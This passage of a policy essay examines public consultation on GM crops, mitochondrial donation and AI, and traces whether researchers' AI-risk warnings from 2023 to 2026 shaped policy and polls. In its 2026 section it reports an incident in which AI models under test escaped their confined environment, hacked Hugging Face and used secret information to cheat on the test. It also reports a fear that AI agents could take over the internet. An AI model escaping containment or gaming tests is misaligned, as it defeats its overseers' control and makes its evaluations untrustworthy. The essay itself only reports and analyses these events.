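On 9 March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced the decision to the Commons. She acknowledged that people were generally uneasy about GM crops and that few supported growing them soon. She then approved one GM maize in principle, with conditions, and opposed the GM beet and oilseed rape tested in farm trials because of the trials' findings on wildlife. John Whittingdale, for the Conservatives, said the debate had shown that 90% of the public opposed commercial growing, and asked what the point of it had been. Beckett replied that the advisers who proposed the debate had intended it to explore people's concerns and questions, never to be a referendum (Hansard, 2004).

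Both were partly right. The 90% figure came from people who had chosen to take part, and the national survey shows how misleading it was. Beckett was right about the original advice, but most people who returned the longer questionnaire could not tell how the results would be used, and the government had a year to explain this between announcing the debate and opening it. Beckett also argued that strict monitoring, labelling and rules to separate GM crops from others met the public's wishes. The evaluators found no clear sign that the debate had contributed to the policy.

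Three weeks later Bayer, the only company with permission to grow the maize, abandoned it. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) quotes the company as saying that the conditions, which it had still not seen in detail, made a five-year-old variety uneconomic. Opponents in the debate got the result they wanted, but through a company's commercial decision. Public hostility may have led ministers to add conditions they would otherwise have skipped, though nobody has shown that it did.

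### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, carry a little DNA of their own. Children inherit this DNA from their mothers, and faults in it can cause fatal disease. Doctors can prevent this by moving the nucleus of the mother's egg, which holds nearly all her genes, into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The child then has DNA from three people. The treatment was illegal in Britain in 2012, when the government asked the fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to find out what the public thought of it.

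The HFEA used five methods (*Public dialogue solving an ethical dilemma*, Civil Service Quarterly, 2015). Thirty people from varied backgrounds met twice in workshops across three cities. Interviewers questioned almost 1,000 people in a representative survey. The HFEA also held two open meetings, ran a small focus group of patients, and invited anyone to answer an online questionnaire, which drew more than 1,800 responses. This design avoided one fault of GM Nation? by including the representative survey from the start. Rowe evaluated this exercise as well (Watermeyer and Rowe, *Mitochondria Replacement Consultation*, 2013).

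The HFEA's chair, Lisa Jardine, announced "broad support" in March 2013, according to the Progress Educational Trust. Parliament legalised the technique in February 2015, with the Commons voting 382 to 128 in favour. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of the first eight babies.

Critics complained that the HFEA had misdescribed the results. BioEdge's *Three-parent children in UK possible after HFEA report* cites the Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian group that opposes inherited genetic changes. The group pointed out that most respondents to the online questionnaire were against the technique. The HFEA had good reason to discount the questionnaire, since people who object strongly to something are the most likely to fill in a form about it. But the board of GM Nation? had treated the same kind of evidence as central. If organisers decide how much each method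 counts only after seeing the answers, they can nearly always find a method whose results support their plan.

The complaint about framing is harder to dismiss. Jardine said the support was for giving families at risk the chance of a healthy child, which few people would oppose. The name of the technique also favoured approval. "Mitochondria replacement" suggests that doctors swap a small faulty part, but they actually move the nucleus. People who heard instead about a permanent change that girls would pass on to their own children might have answered differently. The workshops did give people time to raise such questions. Nobody ran the consultation with both descriptions, so the effect of the wording is unknown.

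It is also unclear how much the consultation influenced Parliament. MPs also had three scientific reviews of the technique's safety and had met families who had lost children. Still, the debate took place before any British clinic could offer the treatment, and a "no" would have kept it illegal. GM Nation? came later in the technology's development, and a "no" would have had less effect, because trials of the crops had begun years earlier and EU approvals already covered some of them.

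### Asking the public about AI

People consistently say they want to be involved in decisions about AI that affect their daily lives, according to *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023), a review of British and some foreign research for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body. Most of the evidence came from surveys (14 studies), along with nine exercises in which people had time to learn about the subject and discuss it. Politicians' interest has faded. A House of Commons committee called for more public dialogue on AI in 2016, but the phrase "public dialogue" had disappeared from government statements on AI policy by 2024, according to *Making good* (O’Keeffe, 2025).

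The exercises below are among the better documented. The organisers or their partners wrote each published account, so none of the exercises has had the kind of independent scrutiny that GM Nation? received.

| Exercise | Question | People | Views | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute (2024–2025) | What does "public good" mean, and how could AI serve it? | 47 people in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton | No count of changed minds. People wanted fairness, protection for the vulnerable and more local control | None attached |
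| OpenAI (2025) | Which of several chatbot answers to a contentious request is best? | Just over 1,000 people in many countries | No discussion, so no shift to measure. People mostly agreed with the company's published rules | OpenAI changed some of its rules and put off or declined other changes |
| Meta and Stanford University (2023), a deliberative poll | How should chatbots advise people and behave towards them? | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | More people thought AI had a positive impact after discussion than before | Meta said the results would inform its work |
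| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (2023) | Which principles should a chatbot follow? | About 1,000 Americans | People voted alone on each other's suggestions. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own | Anthropic trained an experimental model on them, and in 2024 added a principle on disability rights to its main models |

Companies ran the two exercises that changed something, both on their own products, which is unsurprising because a company can change its rules quickly and without a vote. The changes were small, and each company chose which to accept. The people in O'Keeffe's study had the broadest question and the most time, but nobody with power over AI had asked for their answer. They doubted that programmes that start from AI and look for social problems to solve would do the public much good.

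None of the four addressed whether companies should build more capable systems at all. The public has had no formal part in that decision, though it is the most important one if researchers such as Hinton and Bengio are right about the danger.

Governments have not timed public consultation much better. Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends between February and April 2024 to discuss AI in the European Union. Advising on later priorities was a reasonable purpose for the panel, but EU negotiators had already made the largest decision of the period in December 2023, when they agreed on the main terms of the AI Act.

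Discussion made participants in the Meta poll more favourable to AI, but it made the GM groups more worried about GM crops. Support also rose in the Nesta workshops on an AI tool for social workers. A chatbot or a note-taking tool offers people an obvious benefit, which early GM crops did not. The organisers of the AI exercises were also friendlier to the technology, or at least had more to gain from it. Either could explain the difference, so researchers can't assume that an informed public will agree or disagree with them.

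### Better decisions or manufactured consent

Supporters of public engagement expect it to improve decisions, because laypeople contribute knowledge and values that experts lack. They also expect less conflict afterwards and more trust in whoever decides. Rowe and colleagues, who are sympathetic to engagement, found little empirical evidence for any of these benefits. Few organisers check whether the benefits occur, partly because many consider an event successful if it takes place.

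Some critics think the real purpose of involving the public is to manufacture consent. Horst and Irwin quote Tony Blair's wish in 2002 for Britain to be a "nation at ease with radical knowledge", and observe that official reports often treat public doubt as an obstacle for dialogue to remove. They also discuss the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who objects to seeking consensus at all because it hides conflicts that democratic politics should bring into the open. Field Reid and her co-authors support engagement but warn that treating it as a tick-box exercise makes decisions less trustworthy.

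GM Nation? gave opponents a platform and a headline figure, so if it was an attempt to manufacture consent, it failed badly. The charge fits the mitochondrial consultation better, because the regulator chose a sympathetic description and reported the result its framing favoured. But a representative survey also found public support for the regulator's position, so the regulator had no need to manufacture consent.

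The evidence for the complaint about lateness is stronger. Four in five people at the main GM meetings made it, and the policy that followed supports it. Engagement has worked best where somebody kept the decision open. In 1976, the city of Cambridge halted the experiments while its review board heard evidence. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country loosen its near-total ban on abortion, and the government put the question to a referendum, where 66% of voters agreed. Irish opinion had been moving that way for years, so the assembly may have revealed the change more than caused it, but it did show politicians that it was safe to act.

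Promising to act on the public's proposals without setting a procedure for doing so can make matters worse. President Emmanuel Macron told the 150 randomly chosen members of France's climate convention that he would pass on their proposals "without filter". He then immediately rejected three of them, and his government weakened others. In early 2021 the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

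This evidence is uncomfortable for many AI researchers, who would rather involve the public once a product exists. By then, participants can usually change how an organisation uses the system, but not whether anyone builds it.

### The researcher's part

Researchers rarely run these exercises, but they have some bargaining power because organisers need them as advisers and witnesses. Suppose a city council wants to consult residents about an AI system that would select benefit claims for fraud checks, and asks a researcher to help.

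1. Fix which decision is open. The researcher should ask the council to write down what it has not yet decided, such as whether to buy the system, and what answer from residents would stop the purchase. If nobody at the council can describe such an answer, or the contract is already signed, the exercise has failed before it starts.

2. Share the framing. Residents should help to write the questions before anyone prints a briefing. GM Nation? did this well, with nine early workshops that let people say what the issues were. The council may want to discuss accuracy when residents want to know why it suspects claimants and not tax avoiders. A chair who keeps ruling the same subject out of order is a sign that the framing belongs to the council alone.

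3. Offer opposed experts. In May 2003 the Danish Board of Technology held a four-day conference on using environmental economics in policy. Economists had to defend their methods against critics in front of a citizen panel, and the panel was not very convinced. Blok thinks they did badly because they failed to examine the values built into their work. He had no access to the panel's private discussions and inferred this from its report, but the advice is sound anyway. The researcher should propose at least one speaker who would reject the system, and let residents choose others. It is a bad sign if every speaker reaches the same conclusion, or if residents first hear the main objection from a newspaper.

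4. State ignorance. If nobody has tested the system on claimants who speak little English, the researcher should say so before someone asks. The jurors at a four-day British citizens' jury on editing human embryos worked with experts who acted as "conversation partners" and did not pose as all-knowing, which its evaluators singled out for praise in Wellcome Connecting Science's *UK Citizens’ Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023). A researcher who has answered every question with confidence by the end of the day has probably bluffed at least once.

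5. Obtain a written reply. The council should promise, before the first meeting, to answer each recommendation by a set date and give reasons for any it rejects. OpenAI did something close to this in 2025 when it published which suggestions it had adopted and which it had not. The reply has failed if it thanks residents for their valuable input and lists only things the council had already planned.

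A researcher who can't get the first and last of these in writing can still take part, but should describe the event as research or a public meeting and tell the residents that nobody has promised to act on what they say.

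## Checking whether AI warnings changed policy

Governments seldom record what they did in response to a public warning, unlike a council that promises its residents a written reply to their advice. When a bill follows an open letter by a few months, the letter's signatories will naturally see a connection. Anyone can check in four steps whether the letter influenced the bill.

1. Date the statement and copy out exactly what it asked for.
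2. Compare news coverage, public opinion, the official agenda and the rules before and after it. (The agenda is what officials discuss and schedule, and a subject can stay on it for years without producing a rule.)
3. Look for officials citing the statement in speeches, bills, veto messages or minutes.
4. List whatever else could have caused the change, such as a new product, an accident, an election, lobbying or an existing plan.

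Political scientists use process tracing to check whether a warning changed a policy. Dates are the most decisive evidence, because a letter can't have inspired a plan that predates it. Citations are weaker evidence than they look, since officials also quote experts to support what they have already decided. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minister persuaded by a warning would quote it 80% of the time, and a minister who had already decided would quote it 40% of the time. A quotation would then only double the odds that the warning persuaded the minister. An internal paper showing that officials weighed the warning before deciding would be much stronger evidence, but governments usually keep such papers private for years.

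### 2023: two letters, a summit and an executive order

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No laboratory stopped. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had set up his own AI company that same month.

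The letter also included less famous requests for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of the most capable systems and the largest computing clusters, watermarks on AI output, and public money for safety research. In April, 12 members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act replied with a letter. They called parts of the original alarmist but agreed with its core message, and asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, to convene a summit.

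The one-sentence statement on extinction followed on 30 May, and it left clearer traces in what politicians said and did than most open letters do. According to YouGov (2023), the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded that he wanted people to be reassured that the government was "looking very carefully at this". On 7 June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Von der Leyen read the statement to the European Parliament in September. On 26 October, a week before the summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak read it out in a speech and announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

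However, on 24 April, five weeks before the statement, Britain had already announced the £100 million taskforce that became the institute. The statement also did not introduce Sunak to the idea of existential threats from AI, because the joint account of his 24 May meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already mentioned them.

Sunak's government changed its mind about AI risk in the spring of 2023. Its white paper of 29 March had proposed no new law and mentioned existential risk only in passing. GPT-4 and the pause letter had appeared earlier that month, probably too late to affect it. In May, Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google and the heads of AI companies met Sunak, but nobody outside the government can say how much each event contributed to the change. Sunak also had his own reason to call a summit, as he said in June that he wanted Britain to be the home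 of global AI safety regulation.

In the American case, the policy matches the warnings more closely, but there is less evidence from citations. Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to report their largest training runs and computing clusters, and told officials to produce guidance on watermarks, much as the pause letter had asked. But the order cites neither 2023 statement, and policy researchers had discussed such measures for years. The White House had published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A film may also have influenced Biden. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had become more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain.

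| Measure | Link to the warnings | Did it bind developers? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit | Sunak quoted the extinction statement beforehand | No | Seoul, Paris and New Delhi held later summits. The US and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration in 2025 |
| British AI Safety Institute | Sunak announced it in the same speech | No, companies choose whether to give it access | The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 |
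| US executive order | Similar content, no citation | Yes, for the largest models | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | None beyond its origin alongside the order and the summit | No | The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |

The only measure with legal force lasted less than 15 months. The institutes have survived, perhaps because they can't compel anyone and a new government can change their names and priorities. In July 2024 a new British government promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by December 2026.

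By the governance tests, the 2023 policy response came early and mostly did not last. Signatories who count the executive order as a success should also take its repeal into account, although researchers are not to blame for the election result that led to it.

### California: researchers on both sides

In February 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths, be able to shut a model down, and pay for a yearly outside audit. The bill had a direct link to an earlier public warning, because one of its sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement the year before.

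Researchers then disagreed publicly about the bill. Hinton and Bengio, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, called it "the bare minimum" for effective regulation. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image database helped start the modern AI boom, wrote in *Fortune* that the bill would hurt universities, small companies and open-weight models. She had recently founded an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that was campaigning against the bill. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun also opposed it.

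The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", and that smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. These arguments resemble those of the bill's academic critics, but Newsom was under other pressures too. He noted in the same message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress had asked him to reject the bill. He might have vetoed it even if the state's computer scientists had all supported it.

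On the day of the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academics, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to help the state work out better rules. In their final report, published in June 2025, they recommended that companies publish their safety practices, the state collect reports of serious incidents, and the law protect employees who raise concerns. They also wrote that evidence for some of the gravest risks had grown since their March draft.

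Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow the report, and the bill's opening findings cite the group by name. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state within 15 days and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Developers don't have to hire an auditor or build a way to shut down a model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

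This is the best-documented link between researchers and a binding rule in the three episodes, and it came through a small panel that the governor commissioned. Open letters may have helped create the demand for a panel, but they don't appear to have determined what it recommended.

SB 53 may have passed for other reasons. The leading companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law required little change from them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, which left California free to act. Newsom also chose the panel himself, and if he wanted a milder bill, he had good reason to choose someone who had opposed the stricter one. Even so, the panel did not tell him that no law was needed.

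### 2026: louder warnings and few rules

The 2026 warnings came from people with more inside knowledge, and one of the warnings followed a real incident. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had broken out of their confined environment, connected to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the system went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". The system had found secret information it could use to cheat on the test. Some people said the AI had gone rogue. Others objected that "rogue" suggests the system had a will of its own, when it was pursuing a goal humans had set.

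After the disclosure, the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Three days later Joe Benton, who had worked on one of the company's safety teams, wrote that he had left too, in order "to hold AI companies accountable". On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. (That forecast comes due between March and September 2027, so readers will be able to check it.)

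Other companies responded fastest. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops at Anthropic, and Sam Altman quickly made a similar commitment for OpenAI. Neither promise depended on a law, and either company can withdraw its own.

President Trump responded a day later. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes him as blaming "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that "won't happen". He added that guardrails were possible, but that the country leading in AI would win and he wanted the US to stay ahead of China. Coxon and Amodei had brought the issue to the president's attention within a week, but he rejected their warnings.

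In November Amodei proposed legislation for the leading laboratories. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

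The plan's details only partly support the charge that it would favour Anthropic. A power to block training would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, and a required wait before using a new model would slow whichever company was ahead. But companies that already have evaluators in their offices would find compliance easier than a newcomer would. Which effect is larger depends on thresholds and fees that the plan doesn't yet specify. Sacks also has an interest in the matter, because he works for a president who opposes a slowdown.

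Governments and international bodies announced a good deal that year. The table separates what had force from what did not.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump's executive order called for early government access to top models | Voluntary |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models | Binding, until the models returned on 1 July |
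| Early August | The US government set up security reviews of advanced models before release | Voluntary, with unclear terms |
| 9 November | Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | A pledge with no deadlines, and without the US, China, Google or Meta |
| 23 November | The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for a global framework within a year | A request |
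| 30 November | The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI | A plan for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |

The dates also rule out the employees' letter as the origin of the August reviews, which came days after it but carried out an idea from June. Weimer (2026), in *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*, dates Trump's order on AI oversight to 2 June, eight weeks before the letter. The only action that compelled a company to do anything also came before the letter. It rested on export controls, which exist to keep technology from foreign rivals. An analysis in Lawfare that October concluded that the administration had in effect created a licensing system while officially denying that it had.

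Earlier warnings may still have contributed. Anthropic restricted a model that April because it was so good at hacking, and told the public why. Officials who acted in June had therefore heard from researchers as well as from their own security staff, but nobody has published a document showing which of the two influenced their decision.

Burnham warned in November that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which was also Coxon's and Amodei's main fear. One would expect this overlap if the September warnings had reached the British government, though it is weaker evidence than a citation. Burnham still indicated that international principles should come before a British law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September.

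### What the polls can test

If warnings change policy through public opinion, opinion should shift after a warning. This is hard to test. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare and that most surveys measure opinion at a single point in time. Detecting a shift requires asking identical questions before and after the warning.

Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Both figures made news in a month full of warnings about AI. But neither question appears in the pollster's table of trends from March, so the figures can't show that concern or distrust rose.

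One question does appear in all the waves. The share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had already risen by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%, and was 53% in September. The public's mood therefore soured before the Hugging Face incident, the employees' letter and the resignations, and did not sour further afterwards. (Chance alone can separate two polls of this size by nearly five points, so a small rise or fall could be hidden.)

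Worry about jobs is a likelier cause of the earlier shift. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% over the same 11 months (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Other pollsters had also recorded growing worry about AI before July. Fox News found in December 2025 that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) describes a Pew survey in which about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, with concern rising among young adults.

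Daily life may be the wrong thing to ask about, because someone can become more afraid of extinction without expecting trouble from a chatbot. The one good American series on that fear comes from the polling company YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans, in the same words, how concerned they are that AI will wipe out humanity. The first reading comes from YouGov's poll of 20,810 adults, the second from YouGov (2023), and the last two from YouGov (2025). MarketingProfs reported the third.

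| When | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern was highest within weeks of the pause letter and was ten points lower at the end of 2024, although AI kept improving and researchers kept warning. This looks like a reaction to the news that faded as coverage declined. The evidence is only suggestive, because nobody asked the question before the letter, and in April 2023 it came after two other questions that may have affected the answers. By June 2025, more than a year before Coxon resigned, most of that drop had reversed.

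By September 2026, liberals were much more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity, a split not visible in the national figure. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. A warning that reached everyone would be unlikely to cause this split by itself. Liberals may have become more worried because a president they oppose defended fast development, while conservatives may have trusted him.

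Other surveys also show attitudes realigning. At the end of 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a shift along party lines since then. The small political gap that Walter and colleagues measured in February 2025 may therefore be out of date, and researchers who were counting on both parties to listen may have less time than they thought.

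The CBS News polls don't allow such a comparison because the pollsters published answers to different questions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in September most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), from May, covers jobs, companies' motives and government policy. Comparing the two headlines would give the misleading impression that Americans' concerns had shifted over the summer from jobs to AI acting on its own to harm people.

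Small changes in a poll's wording can affect results as much as years of news. In December 2025, 75% of British adults told YouGov they were concerned that AI "could eventually pose a threat to humanity", while in June 2025, 43% of Americans were worried that it "will cause the end of the human race". The polls covered different countries, but they also asked different questions, one about a possible threat and the other about extinction. Wording also affects views on policy. *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), by AIPI, which campaigns for AI regulation, found that support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when people could choose safety standards instead.

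#### The British evidence from 2023

The clearest rise in public concern about AI after a warning was in Britain. When YouGov asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, the share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% just after the extinction statement. AI was the only cause chosen more often over those last 15 months. Support for government contingency plans against AI rose by 20 percentage points in about a year, to 64%.

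ChatGPT also appeared in those 15 months, so we can't attribute the whole change to the statement. People weren't very deeply worried, either. They were no more likely than before to expect extinction in their lifetimes. When YouGov asked what came to mind first about AI, 17% said risks to human survival. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* put the figure at 18% during the week of the Bletchley summit, despite another round of alarming headlines.

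#### Whether politicians need to listen

Even if warnings change voters' opinions, legislators may feel little pressure to act, because voters who agree with a warning can still vote based on other issues, such as food prices. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 American voters taken just before the summer of 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

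The autumn polls had similar results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September survey in which 64% of Americans and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too quickly. About eight in ten Americans wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But 39% trusted neither party to do better, so many unhappy voters had no obvious alternative. In AIPI's survey, voters preferred compulsory government review of the most capable models to the voluntary review the government had chosen, by 65% to 22%.

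### Three readings of the record

The first interpretation is that the warnings changed policy. It is most convincing as an explanation of what governments discussed. Sunak and von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement, the Bletchley summit focused mostly on the dangers in that statement, and in 2026 Trump had to respond to Amodei within a day. The interpretation is much less convincing as an explanation of what rules governments adopted. The pause letter did not lead to a pause, and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter had led to no new binding measure by early December 2026, though four months is a short time for a legislature to act.

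The effects of events and warnings are hard to separate, because researchers influence which events the public hears about and what those events seem to mean. A warning can therefore take effect through an event. Someone who favours the second reading would credit the events themselves, saying that ChatGPT is why governments that had ignored AI in 2022 were discussing it in 2023, and that the break-in at Hugging Face made loss of control a news story. But most people would never have heard of the break-in if OpenAI hadn't disclosed it, and Amodei then told readers not to dismiss it as a one-off.

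On the third reading, governments used the warnings for aims they already had. Sunak wanted a role for Britain, the EU had been negotiating its AI Act since 2021, and the Commerce Department had export controls ready to use. Unlike the others, this reading implies that measures should disappear when a government's aims change, even if the danger hasn't. That happened to Biden's order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, although researchers were no less worried than they had been in 2023.

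The third reading fits the binding rules best, and the first fits the speeches and summits. California is a partial exception. A panel of academics shaped the text of a law there, but a governor with his own aims had chosen the panel and the question. On this evidence, researchers can often get a danger discussed, but they get a rule when someone in power already wants one and needs help writing it. Three episodes in two countries are too few to establish a general pattern, and the confidential papers may yet show that some warning mattered more than it now seems.

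### What to write down before speaking

Much of this uncertainty is avoidable. Researchers register their hypotheses before an experiment so that nobody can change them afterwards, and a speaker can do the same before a warning. Suppose a group plans an open letter asking Congress to make AI companies report serious incidents. A week before publication, its members could deposit a dated document with a university library or an online registry. It should contain:

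- **The request and the person who could grant it.** "A committee chair schedules a vote on compulsory incident reports" is a result that an outsider can check. "Policymakers take the risk seriously" is not.
- **What is already coming.** The group should list every relevant bill, order and consultation, with dates. Had the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" done so, nobody could have credited them with the August reviews or accused them of claiming the credit.
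- **A forecast with and without the letter.** They might give the vote a 10% chance within a year if they stay silent and 15% if they publish. A single letter can't test such a forecast, but a record of 20 could show whether open letters usually do as much as their authors expect.
- **The evidence that would change their minds.** For example, they could agree that if no official has mentioned the letter in a hearing, bill or speech after 12 months, they will try briefings instead.
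- **The poll questions they will use.** They should take the exact wording from an existing series and commit to reporting the answers whatever they are.

One of those questions should be on a subject the letter doesn't touch. If concern about loss of control rises after publication, concern about AI in general may have risen as well. Subtracting one change from the other gives a better estimate:

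effect = (change in the target question) − (change in the comparison question)

To use invented numbers, if concern about loss of control rises from 40% to 47% while opposition to data centres rises from 50% to 54%, the estimate is the seven-point rise minus the four-point rise, or three points. This works only if the two would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which the group should check against past polls. Data centres would have been a poor comparison in 2026, when opposition to them jumped in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys while people's general outlook on AI hardly changed.

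Detecting a three-point change also takes a bigger poll than most groups can afford. With separate samples before and after, a survey needs about 4,400 people each time to have an 80% chance of finding a real change of that size. Asking the same people twice takes fewer people, because differences between individuals no longer add noise to the result. In the Annenberg surveys, following the same individuals cut the margin of error on the expected effect of AI from 4.8 points to 3.7. The same reduction would lower the required sample from 4,400 to about 2,600. The simplest way to do this is to ask a pollster who already runs such a panel to repeat a question.

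Briefings can show more clearly than polls whether a warning changed policy, because the speaker chooses who receives them. A group with time to meet 60 legislators could draw 30 names at random, brief those first and brief the rest three months later. If, before the second round, more of the first 30 than of the others have asked a question about incident reports or co-sponsored a bill, the briefing probably helped. With 30 people in each half, the comparison would detect only a large effect, and legislators talking to each other would shrink the difference. The result would still be better evidence than any of the open letters of 2023 to 2026 produced.
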